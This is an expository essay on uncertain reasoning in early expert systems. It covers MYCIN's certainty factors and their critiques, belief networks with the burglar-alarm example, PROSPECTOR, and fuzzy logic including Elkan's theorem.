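The best-known early criticism, Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), showed that much of the scheme could be derived from probability theory. MYCIN's functions for accumulating belief or disbelief follow from Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are independent both in the whole population and among the people with (or without) the disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan had proposed the functions on intuitive grounds without mentioning these conditions.

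The conditions are severe. Suppose one person in 11 has a disease, and a finding with an MB of 0.7 raises the probability eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. An independent second finding must multiply the probability by its own factor, which can be at most 11/8 because the result can't exceed 1. This limits the second finding's MB to less than 0.04. An expert who gave both findings an MB of 0.7 would have contradicted himself and had no way of noticing.

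Adams also found that CFs can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80 to 90 per cent and of another from 20 to 80 per cent. The first is still more probable, but its CF is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75. The function for AND can also give wrong results. An organism can't be both a streptococcus and a staphylococcus, but if each has a CF of 0.4, the function also gives 0.4 to the statement that it is both.

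Adams accepted that MYCIN worked well. He thought its chains of reasoning were too short and its hypotheses too simple for these faults to do much damage, but warned that they might do more in other fields. MYCIN's builders agreed that the faults would have put a program at risk if it had to name a single best diagnosis. MYCIN listed the leading organisms and chose drugs to cover them all, so the exact order of the organisms mattered less.

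### Heckerman's reinterpretation

The original definition also contradicts the combining functions, as Heckerman (2013) showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, which first appeared in 1986. Under the definition, the result depends on the order in which the program applies the evidence, whereas the functions give the same result in any order. For example, a hypothesis might have a probability of 40 per cent, with one finding that has a CF of 0.7 and another with a CF of −0.5. If the program applies the supporting finding first, the probability rises to 82 per cent and the contrary finding then halves it to 41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20 per cent and then rises to 76.

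The cause is a lopsided scale. The definition measures an increase against the distance to 1 and a decrease against the distance to 0, and both distances shift as evidence comes in. Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, for example that order should not matter. He added a requirement that equal evidence for and against should cancel, which MYCIN's combining function already met. He proved that any measure with these properties that depends only on a hypothesis's probability before and after the evidence must be a function of the likelihood ratio, the *L* by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. In a later review, Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the version that fits MYCIN's revised functions for two rules exactly:

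CF = (*L* − 1) / *L* if *L* is at least 1, and CF = *L* − 1 if *L* is below 1.

The clinic's symptom and laboratory test, with likelihood ratios of 8 and 3, together raised the probability from 10 to 73 per cent. Under the 1975 definition their CFs are 0.41 and 0.17, which MYCIN's function combines into 0.51, a probability of only 56 per cent. Under Heckerman's version the CFs are 0.875 and 0.667, which the function combines into 0.958, or 23/24. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 24, the product of 8 and 3.

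Van Melle changed the combining function because its results looked wrong, and his version agrees with Bayes' rule. A total CF of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and a contrary rule of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of one fifth. Their product is 200, which corresponds to a CF of 0.995, exactly what the revised function gives.

The drift towards 1 is also less alarming when CFs stand for likelihood ratios. The 22 weak rules that reach 0.90 multiply the odds by about 10, which raises the probability of a disease from a prior of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. This is reasonable if the 22 findings are independent. However, the physicians who supplied MYCIN's numbers thought of them roughly as P(*h* | *e*), the probability after the evidence, so to them a CF of 0.90 would have meant near certainty.

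Heckerman's proof allows infinitely many versions of the scale, so an expert's number is ambiguous on its own. In a slightly different version, CF = (*L* − 1) / (*L* + 1), a CF of 0.7 means a likelihood ratio of 5.7 instead of 3.3. He suggested asking the expert a more precise question: if the hypothesis had a probability of one half before the evidence, what would its probability be given the evidence?

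Under this reinterpretation, certainty factors also require stronger independence assumptions than simple Bayes, whose assumptions Shortliffe and Buchanan had devised them to avoid. Two rules for a hypothesis combine correctly only if their evidence is conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Simple Bayesian programs assume independence only within each listed disease, which is easier to satisfy. Suppose patients with disease B always have two particular signs and patients with disease C never have either. Within each disease, learning about one sign adds nothing about the other. But among patients without disease A, a mixture of B and C, the two signs always occur together, so a program that counts both against A counts the same evidence twice. MYCIN, with its long list of organisms, faced this situation constantly.

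The chain function fits less well. Heckerman gives the example of a rule, with a CF of 0.4, that an extrovert is likely to do social work. A taste for solo backpacking counts against being an extrovert, so it should slightly lower the belief that somebody does social work. MYCIN's function gives a CF of 0, because a rule has no effect when the program disbelieves its condition. In the 1986 paper Heckerman concluded that no probabilistic reading fits this function, though in the later review he called it a close approximation.

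### MYCIN against the physicians

The quality of MYCIN's advice gave its builders a good answer to such criticism. They first tested it on blood infections, in two studies described in *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of their book. In each, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases and approved about 75 per cent of it. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague, and nobody knew what score a human expert would have got.

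Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tried to fix both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, and the team added the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

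| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the human prescribers failed seven times in total, five of them in the same case of tuberculous meningitis. The physicians who had actually treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they did it by prescribing two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of these one drug or none would have been enough. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority of the raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of them preferred a combination.

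MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the result is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it outperformed them. The result is still impressive, particularly because the raters thought so little of the human prescriptions. But all ten patients had the kind of illness that the new rules covered, so the test couldn't show how the program behaved outside its scope. According to Wyatt, physicians never used MYCIN routinely, and the team retired it in the early 1980s.

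### Rounding off the numbers

The blinded test evaluated the whole program, so it could not isolate the effect of the certainty factors. Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested that effect in a 1979 study, reported in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Using the same ten meningitis cases, they rounded every rule's CF to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They kept the same combining functions and checked whether the list of likely organisms or the recommended treatment changed.

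| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with a changed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Rounding CFs to a five-interval scale turns 0.05 into 0 and 0.15 into 0.2, yet it changed none of the ten patients' treatments. Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten would have received the same treatment. MYCIN's builders concluded that the rules did not depend on finely tuned numbers. This seems to count against Yu's 1976 claim that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their CFs.

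However, the finer scales were an easy test, because the most common values in MYCIN's rules apart from certainty, 0.8 and 0.2, lie exactly on the ten-interval and five-interval scales, so rounding left many rules unchanged. On the two-interval scale, rounding turns every 0.2 into 0 and every 0.8 into 1, which probably explains the jump to nine changed lists. Rounding can also make two rules equally strong, but it never ranks a weaker rule above a stronger one. The study therefore doesn't show that MYCIN would have tolerated systematically wrong numbers, and it covered only ten cases.

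MYCIN's builders could explain most of the stability. Chains of rules were short and conditions often passed on a CF of 1, so multiplying CFs changed them little. Often only one rule reached a given conclusion, so there were no CFs to combine. One drug usually works against many organisms, so the list of organisms could change without affecting the prescription.

Most of MYCIN's knowledge therefore lay in which findings its rules linked to which organisms, and which drugs they listed as working against them. The certainty factors (CFs) mattered only as a rough distinction between strong and weak evidence. Yu and colleagues similarly credited MYCIN's success to a knowledge base more detailed than most physicians' knowledge of meningitis, a systematic search that always considered rare diseases, experienced clinicians' sense of which findings mattered, and frequent updates. The CFs recorded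 some of that clinical sense, but the other three advantages did not depend on how MYCIN calculated certainty. This supports Feigenbaum's claim that the power lay in the knowledge, and it means that better arithmetic could have improved MYCIN's advice only a little.

MYCIN's builders acknowledged weaknesses in the theory. In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that made several of the same criticisms. It outlined five alternative models and recommended a careful look at one that used prior probabilities. The team never built that model, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. Some members also thought it was better to ask experts for one number per rule than for two or more for the sake of theory. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team to say whether they were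 modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think. They said neither, because they wanted a program that made good decisions and that physicians could understand.

This is a fair defence of MYCIN but a weak one of certainty factors. If much cruder numbers would have led to nearly the same prescriptions, then good prescriptions are not evidence for the calculus that produced the numbers. Heckerman similarly suggested that detailed reasoning about uncertainty may not have been critical to MYCIN's performance. By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe described their work on certainty factors as "a somewhat groping effort" and included a study of Dempster-Shafer theory in their book. Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the model's theoretical and practical limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They recommended belief networks, which represent the dependencies between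 variables as a graph and follow probability theory throughout.

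## Why a number on a rule cannot stand for everything else

Part of MYCIN's appeal was that a builder could add a rule without reworking the others. Heckerman traced the main faults of certainty factors to this convenience, arguing in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that the scheme treated uncertain rules as if they were as self-contained as logical ones, though they usually are not.

### Detachment and locality

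A rule "if *e* then *h*" is modular if a program that knows *e* can conclude *h* however it established *e* and whatever else it knows. Heckerman credits Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, with separating these two conditions in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). The first is called detachment and the second locality.

Logical rules obey both principles. Once we know that two lines are parallel, we know that they never meet. It makes no difference whether somebody measured the lines or proved the result, and no later discovery about them can change the answer. (Rules with exceptions, such as McCarthy's "birds fly", are less secure, so the contrast is with strict logic, where nobody withdraws a conclusion.)

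The rule "if the car does not start, then the tank may be empty" is uncertain. A mechanic who finds that the radio is also dead will suspect the battery and think an empty tank less likely than before. The strength of the rule depends on what else the mechanic has noticed, which violates locality.

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, distinguished two kinds of modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if a builder can add or delete one without editing the others and the program still runs, and semantically modular if the others also remain correct. MYCIN's rules were syntactically modular by design, and its builders tended to assume that this made them semantically modular too. When Jan Aikins complained in 1976 about Victor Yu's meningitis rules, the problem was semantic modularity. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that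 Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded, at the end of their book, that many MYCIN rules lacked it. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), from the same Stanford laboratory, identified the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, another medical expert system.

Semantic modularity can fail in very simple problems. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, describe three opaque jars of jelly beans. One holds a white bean and a black bean, one holds two white beans, and one holds two black beans. A player receives a jar at random, draws a bean, looks at it and puts it back. If the first bean is black, the chance that the player has the mixed jar is still one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a CF of 0. If the player has already drawn a white bean, a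 black one proves that the jar is the mixed one, so the same rule should have a CF of 1, but a rule can hold only one CF.

### The burglar alarm in certainty factors

The best-known example is a story by Jin Kim and Pearl, which Heckerman retells with certainty factors. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Dr Watson telephones to say that he can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes also rings Mrs Gibbons, who drinks occasionally but is far more reliable, and she reports the alarm too. Holmes's rule base has three rules:

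- If Watson calls, then the alarm has sounded (0.5).
- If Mrs Gibbons calls, then the alarm has sounded (0.9).
- If the alarm has sounded, then there is a burglary (0.99).

MYCIN's function for supporting rules gives the alarm a CF of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The chain function then gives burglary a CF of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, which is still a sensible result.

Holmes now remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm. He turns on the radio and hears a report of one. Two more rules cover this:

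- If the radio reports an earthquake, then there was an earthquake (0.9998).
- If there was an earthquake, then the alarm has sounded (0.95).

The newscast therefore supports the alarm with a CF of 0.9998 × 0.95, or about 0.95, which raises the alarm's total CF from 0.95 to 0.9975. The burglary rule then raises the CF for burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. It should have fallen, because the earthquake explains the alarm and gives Holmes less reason to suspect a burglar.

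The alarm is more certain than before, so that step is correct. The error comes at the next step because, under detachment, the program has only the number 0.9975 and no record of where it came from. Pearl distinguished between diagnostic inferences, which run from an effect to its cause, and predictive inferences, which run from a cause to its effect. The telephone calls are effects of the alarm, so belief that comes from them can safely pass on to the alarm's possible causes, but the earthquake is a cause of the alarm, so belief that comes from it should not pass on to a rival cause.

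### A rule for every combination

An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of −0.7. Under MYCIN's revised function for conflicting evidence, this lowers the CF for burglary from 0.99 to 0.96, which is still higher than the 0.94 before Holmes turned on the radio. The builder could also delete the rule from earthquake to alarm. The CF for burglary would then fall to 0.80, which is the right direction, but the program could no longer predict that an earthquake will set off the alarm.

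This version also fails if nobody has telephoned. Holmes then has no alarm to explain, so news of an earthquake should not change his belief in a burglary, but the new rule lowers it to −0.70. The earthquake counts against a burglary only when there is evidence of an alarm, so the rule violates locality.

To get every case right, the builder has to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz do this for a simpler version of the story with a single caller:

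| Telephone call | Earthquake on the radio | CF for burglary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | −0.01 |
| no | no | −0.05 |

With two callers there are eight combinations. If Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues. Ten yes-or-no clues would produce 1,024 combinations. The rules would also be hard to maintain. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine that Holmes realises it is April Fools' Day and that he played a prank on his neighbour a year ago. Accounting for this doubles the number of rules, although it affects only how much he should trust the call.

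This amounts to going back to the decision table the garage's rules came from. Rules were attractive because each could leave out whatever didn't affect its answer, but here every observation affects the answer.

### Reports that share a source

Heckerman takes another example from the decision analyst Max Henrion. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, somebody hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands of people have died. If each report has a CF of 0.6, the three combine to 0.94. If all three outlets turn out to have relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add almost nothing and the CF should drop to about 0.6, but the program still combines three separate rules and gets 0.94. The combining function can also make the opposite mistake, by giving too little weight to negatively correlated evidence.

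A rule base can avoid the double counting if it has a term for the shared source. Watson's and Mrs Gibbons's calls also share a source, the alarm, and the program handles them correctly because both calls lead to "the alarm has sounded" and only one rule leads from there to burglary. Heckerman counts this as an improvement on the simple Bayesian programs, which would treat the two calls as independent signs of a burglary. A builder could similarly connect all three news reports to a statement about the interview, but only if they knew about the interview when writing the rules.

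### The alarm as a belief network

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct probabilistic dependence. Arrows usually run from cause to effect. In the alarm story, arrows run from burglary to alarm and from earthquake to alarm. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

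The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses the story with the following illustrative numbers. On any day the probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both occur, 0.94 if there is only a burglary, 0.29 if there is only an earthquake, and 0.001 if there is neither. In a million days we would expect:

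| Events | Days | Days on which the alarm sounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| burglary and earthquake | 2 | 2 |
| burglary only | 998 | 938 |
| earthquake only | 1,998 | 579 |
| neither | 997,002 | 997 |

The alarm sounds on about 2,516 days, and there is a burglary on 940 of them, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.37. If Holmes then learns that there was an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain, with 581 alarms and about two burglaries, and the probability falls to 0.003. If he learns that there was no earthquake, it rises to 0.48. If he hears of an earthquake but knows nothing about the alarm, the probability of a burglary stays at 0.001, because no arrow connects the two. Once the alarm has sounded, an earthquake counts against a burglary because of the four probabilities for the alarm, and the builder wrote no separate rule for it.

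These numbers don't match the certainty factors in Holmes's rules, so the results aren't directly comparable. Heckerman's own belief network allows a fairer test. In it, Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm has sounded and 0.4 if it hasn't. That likelihood ratio of 2 is a CF of 0.5 in Heckerman's version of the scale, the same as in the rule. The other CFs also match. In this network the two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, which corresponds to a CF of 0.94, the same as the rules gave. When the newscast arrives, the correct multiplier falls to about 6, a CF of 0.83, but the rules went up to 0.99, a multiplier of 80. The rules had accurate numbers but went wrong because they passed the earthquake's effect through the alarm to the burglary.

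The network's prior probability of a burglary is 1 in 10,000, so even after two calls the probability is only about 0.16 per cent, although the CF is 0.94.

Belief networks have a weaker kind of modularity. Each missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence, and the builder chooses these one variable at a time. For example, there is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call because once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary doesn't affect whether Watson rings. If Holmes suspected Watson of being the burglar, he could add that arrow. To account for April Fools' Day, the builder adds one variable with an arrow to the call and re-estimates only the call's probability table.

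Experts also find it easier to supply the numbers in this form. Heckerman cites research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, according to which physicians would rather judge how likely a disease is to cause a symptom than how strongly the symptom indicates the disease. The first quantity is fairly stable, whereas the second changes with how common the disease and other possible causes of the symptom are. MYCIN-style rules generally needed the second judgement, because they had to run from evidence to conclusion.

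### What the number leaves out

Heckerman explains these failures by the difference between logical and uncertain rules. A logical rule describes a relationship that we can see in full, whereas an uncertain rule has exceptions, which its number summarizes. A burglary doesn't always trigger an alarm, and the 0.94 summarizes all the hidden mechanisms that might prevent it. Russell and Norvig list some of them, including high humidity, cut wires and a dead mouse stuck inside the bell. The number reflects how often such things happen, but not which of them happened or what else they affect.

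That lost information matters as soon as a program combines two rules. Suppose a house has two alarms and each fails in 5 per cent of burglaries. If the failures have unrelated causes, both alarms fail in 0.25 per cent of burglaries. If they fail only when a burglar cuts off the electricity, both fail in 5 per cent. The rule for each alarm would have the same number in both cases, so no function of the two numbers can be right for both. Pearl argues more generally that the form of a statement is a good guide to combining what it describes, but nearly useless for combining its unstated exceptions.

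Summaries are still valuable, because a probability covers the endless exceptions of McCarthy's qualification problem without listing them. Pearl compares reasoning with exceptions to crossing a minefield with a postcard-sized map, which has no room for every mine but can mark the more dangerous areas. Russell and Norvig likewise observe that this lets a small program cope with a very large world, at least approximately. The approximation is good if the exceptions keep occurring at the usual rate and the builder has given any cause that affects several variables, such as a power cut, its own variable.

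### PROSPECTOR's likelihood ratios

Since certainty factors turned out to amount to likelihood ratios, a builder might hope to avoid their problems by using likelihood ratios directly. Duda and colleagues had done so at SRI, a research institute in California, and their method became the basis of PROSPECTOR, an expert system that advised geologists where to look for minerals. Each hypothesis in PROSPECTOR had a prior probability, and each rule had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent.

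In the first section's clinic, the symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 8. The second ratio applies to patients without the symptom. Since 20 per cent of the sick and 90 per cent of the others lack it, the program multiplies the odds by 20/90, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability of disease from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. When the evidence is uncertain, the program interpolates between the prior probability and the probability it would assign if the evidence were certain.

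PROSPECTOR's scheme is better than MYCIN's. Each number has an exact meaning, which can be explained to an expert, the program takes account of how common a hypothesis is, and a missing sign counts as evidence. But a PROSPECTOR rule still applies whatever else the program knows. With Russell and Norvig's numbers, a report of an earthquake raises the probability that the alarm has sounded from 0.3 per cent to 29 per cent. A PROSPECTOR-style rule from alarm to burglary would then raise the probability of a burglary from 0.1 per cent to about 11 per cent, although it should not change.

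Although PROSPECTOR used genuine probabilities, Pearl put it in the same class as MYCIN because it made the same mistake. He called both systems extensional, meaning that they compute the certainty of a complex statement from the certainties of its parts, as logic does with truth values. Intensional systems, in his terms, attach probabilities to whole states of the world and work out the certainty of any statement from those. He described extensional systems as convenient to compute with but "semantically sloppy", and intensional systems as clear but computationally clumsy.

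### The dispute over probability

Probability theory gives the right answer in the alarm story, but the builders of expert systems abandoned it, mainly for practical reasons. Like the early diagnostic programs, a probabilistic expert system needed far too many numbers unless its builders assumed conditional independence, which was usually false. With 30 yes-or-no variables, a table with the probability of every combination has more than a billion entries. According to Russell and Norvig, efficient algorithms for belief networks did not yet exist, and probabilistic methods were out of favour from about 1975 to 1988. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz add in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that many researchers thought probability could not express the rich structure of human knowledge.

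Certainty factors appeared to avoid the problem because they did not explicitly require independence. Schocken replied in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* (2013, but dating from the 1980s) that whether two findings are independent is a fact about the field, just as mass is a fact about a brick, so dependence remains even when the notation can't express it. This seems right, and Heckerman's proof supports it by showing that any consistent modular scheme assumes independence, whether or not its designers say so.

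The advocates of probability were a minority at first. Parsons writes that the organisers of the first conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence held it in 1985 because they felt their views were not getting a fair hearing. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that the many other schemes were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". His main argument was that a probability is a measure of belief, which an expert can state with or without a long record of similar cases. Many critics took it to be a frequency, which would require such a record. Henrion and colleagues similarly blamed a common misunderstanding for the idea that probabilistic methods need large amounts of data. A person can assign a probability to an event that has never happened and use Bayes' rule to update it when data arrive.

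The statistician Dennis Lindley claimed in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability could do better anything that the alternatives could do. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, had already argued in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1985) that conventional probability could not answer questions about vague terms, such as how likely it is that Mary is not very young.

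These arguments did not remove the practical objection, because treating probabilities as beliefs still leaves a billion numbers to specify. Belief networks can need far fewer. In Russell and Norvig's example, if each of the 30 variables depends directly on five others, the network needs only 960 numbers. The saving depends on the builder finding a graph with few arrows. For the alarm story with two neighbours, drawing arrows from cause to effect leads to ten numbers, but a badly chosen order of variables can require 31, as many as the full table. Computing answers can also be intractable in large, densely connected networks. Even so, by the 1990s belief networks were practical enough for Microsoft to use them in the Windows printer troubleshooter.

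Programs with certainty factors could still give good advice despite the problem in the alarm story. Russell and Norvig point out that nearly all of their rule bases were either purely diagnostic, like MYCIN's, or purely predictive, so they did not combine rules like the ones about the earthquake and the burglary. Schocken suggested that experienced builders also broke problems up with intermediate conclusions, as the alarm does for the two neighbours' calls, until the remaining pieces of evidence were roughly independent. That would explain how MYCIN performed so well with a faulty calculus. But this depended on careful builders, and their task became harder as rule bases grew. According to Russell and Norvig, people who added rules found that they had to adjust the CFs of many others, which modularity was supposed to make unnecessary.

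### What the builder still has to list

A belief network handles the alarm story well because its builder thought of earthquakes. Before choosing any probabilities, the builder has to choose the variables and their possible values. The network can then answer any question about those variables and no others. In the million days above, the alarm sounds 997 times with neither a burglary nor an earthquake, about 40 per cent of all alarms. The 0.001 in the table covers these cases, so the network can correctly give a 40 per cent chance that something else set off the alarm, but it can't distinguish a mouse from a fire.

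Builders often add such a catch-all. Russell and Norvig describe a "leak node", an extra cause that stands for everything the builder did not name. It stops the program from forcing every fault onto a listed cause. But somebody has to estimate how often unnamed causes occur, which is hardest for causes nobody has met.

Russell and Norvig also acknowledge that ordinary belief networks cannot completely represent situations in computer vision or language understanding, because nobody can list the variables without knowing in advance which objects will turn up. They describe relational probability models, which state dependencies once for a whole class, such as all students, and can be extended to cases where it is uncertain whether two names refer to one person. The builder still defines the classes and the relations between them.

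Henrion and colleagues accept that any model of a real situation is incomplete, and say that the main difficulty is identifying what matters and ignoring the rest. Their test is whether adding a detail would be likely to change the decision, which helps an analyst choose among details that somebody has already suggested. In Heckerman and Horvitz's story, Holmes remembered the prank himself. The network then needed one new variable and one revised table, but nothing in it would have led him to think of the prank.

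## Fuzzy logic and vague terms

In Holmes's belief network the alarm either sounds or it doesn't, and the probabilities express only how sure he is. Words like "dim" have no such sharp boundary. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to handle them, and fuzzy logic developed from that work. By the early 1990s manufacturers had built fuzzy logic into a camcorder and a car's automatic transmission, but it was less clear whether it could help an expert system reason. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that it generally could not. *IEEE Expert* printed his article with 15 replies and his answer to them.

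### Degrees of truth

People who agree that a room is at 24°C can still disagree about whether it is warm, because "warm" has no exact boundary. Fuzzy logic gives the statement "the room is warm" a degree of truth between 0 and 1, say 0.6. A degree of belief instead measures uncertainty, as when somebody outside the room is 60 per cent sure that the thermometer reads above 23°C. She could resolve that uncertainty by checking the thermometer, but the reading would not settle whether 24°C is warm.

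The builder defines a vague term with a membership function, which assigns a degree of truth to every possible measurement. For "warm", the function might be 0 up to 18°C and 1 from 28°C, with a straight line between them, so that 24°C gets 0.6. The builder chooses both temperatures.

Elkan doubted that the two kinds of degree were always distinct. He suggested that the degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is "tall" might be the probability that people would call somebody of that height tall. This is a reasonable account of where such numbers could come from, but it is a probability about how people use a word, and measuring the person again would not change it.

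Zadeh's basic rules for combining degrees of truth are short:

| Statement | Degree of truth |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | the smaller of the two degrees |
| A or B | the larger of the two degrees |
| not A | 1 minus the degree of A |

Nguyen, Kreinovich and Shekhter note in *On the Possibility of Using Complex Values in Fuzzy Logic* that Zadeh also proposed multiplying the degrees for "and" and mentioned that other versions were possible.

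MYCIN used fuzzy logic's functions for "and" and "or", but applied them to degrees of belief. Adams found that it could therefore give a CF of 0.4 to an organism being two species at once. Two of Elkan's respondents, deSilva and Attikiouzel of the University of Western Australia, made a similar complaint about fuzzy logic. In their example, John Doe's aeroplane has crashed somewhere remote, and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and so does "John Doe is both dead and alive", which should get 0.

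The example is a good objection to using these functions for belief, but not to using them for vagueness. Calling a room at 24 degrees "warm and not warm" to degree 0.4 is a reasonable way to describe a borderline case, but John Doe is either alive or dead. Dubois, Prade and Smets, who worked on fuzzy sets and uncertainty, replied to Elkan that many discussions of fuzzy expert systems miss this distinction. No function of the degrees of belief in two statements can give the right degree of belief in "both" for every pair. For doubt about yes-or-no statements, they recommended possibility theory, a related method that Zadeh published in 1978. If nobody knows anything about the crash, "alive" and "dead" each have a possibility of 1, and "both" has a possibility of 0.

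### A fan controller worked by hand

Most working uses of fuzzy logic are controllers, programs that repeatedly read sensors and adjust a machine. The following invented controller for a fan has two rules:

- If the room is warm and the air is humid, then run the fan at 80 per cent of full speed.
- If the room is not warm or the air is not humid, then run the fan at 20 per cent.

"Warm" has the membership function above. Membership in "humid" rises in a straight line from 0 at 30 per cent humidity to 1 at 80 per cent. One cycle goes as follows.

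1. The sensors read 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity.
2. The room is warm to degree 0.6, and the air is humid to degree (70 − 30) / 50 = 0.8.
3. The condition of the 80 per cent rule holds to the smaller of 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.6.
4. The room is not warm to degree 0.4 and the air is not humid to degree 0.2. The condition of the 20 per cent rule holds to the larger of these, which is 0.4.
5. The controller averages the two speeds, weighting each by the degree of its rule: (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 56. The fan runs at 56 per cent.

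This way of averaging comes from Takagi and Sugeno, and Dubois and colleagues describe it as common in fuzzy control. Other controllers use rules whose conclusions are also vague, such as "run the fan fast", and need a final step called defuzzification to get a number.

At 25 degrees the same arithmetic gives 62 per cent, and at 23 degrees it gives 50. If "warm" were a yes-or-no term with a boundary at 23.5 degrees, the fan would jump from 20 to 68 per cent as the temperature passed that point, and might keep jumping back and forth. *Fuzzy Logic*, an encyclopedia entry, gives this smooth change in fan speed as one of the two basic reasons fuzzy controllers are popular. The other is that people can easily read the rules and so build them by trial and error.

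Nothing in the calculation is a guess about a fact. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 describe how well a known situation fits each rule.

### Elkan's theorem

Elkan's mathematical argument concerned a version of fuzzy logic with four assumptions. The first three are the table's functions for "and" (the smaller degree), "or" (the larger degree) and "not" (1 minus the degree). The fourth is that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth.

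The effect of this last assumption depends on which statements count as equivalent. Take the rule "if the air is humid, then the room is warm", and write A for "the air is humid" and B for "the room is warm". Ordinary two-valued logic allows a builder to rewrite the rule in at least two ways:

- not (A and not B), meaning that the air is not humid without the room being warm
- B or (not A and not B), meaning that the room is warm, or else it is neither humid nor warm

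Suppose A has degree 1/4 and B has degree 1/3. The first form then has the value 1 − min(1/4, 2/3) = 3/4, and the second has the value max(1/3, min(3/4, 2/3)) = 2/3. If the two forms must have equal values, A and B cannot both have these degrees. *Feedback on Elkan Paper*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, suggests these figures as a quick check.

The general proof follows the same lines. Write *a* and *b* for the two degrees, and suppose that *a* is less than *b* and that *b* is at most 1/2. The first form then equals 1 − *a* and the second equals 1 − *b*, so they differ. The fourth assumption therefore rules out every such pair. A and B can be any statements, so the builder may also swap them or replace either with its negation, which gives eight versions of the same restriction. Together they leave only two possibilities:

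*b* = *a* or *b* = 1 − *a*.

Under Elkan's theorem, if any statement has a truth degree of 1, every other statement must have a degree of 1 or 0, so nothing can be warm to degree 0.6. Elkan concluded that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic reduces to two-valued logic.

### Must fuzzy logic keep the classical equivalences?

Most of the replies accepted the algebra and rejected the fourth assumption. Zadeh traced the problem to the law of the excluded middle. The statement "B or (not A and not B)" expands to "(B or not A) and (B or not B)". The last part, "the room is warm or not warm", is always true in two-valued logic but has a degree of only 0.6 in fuzzy logic for a room at 24 degrees. Fuzzy logic was designed this way, so in Zadeh's view Elkan had shown only that a logic with degrees of truth does not obey a law for logics without them. Enrique Ruspini of SRI similarly replied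 that Elkan had found that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems.

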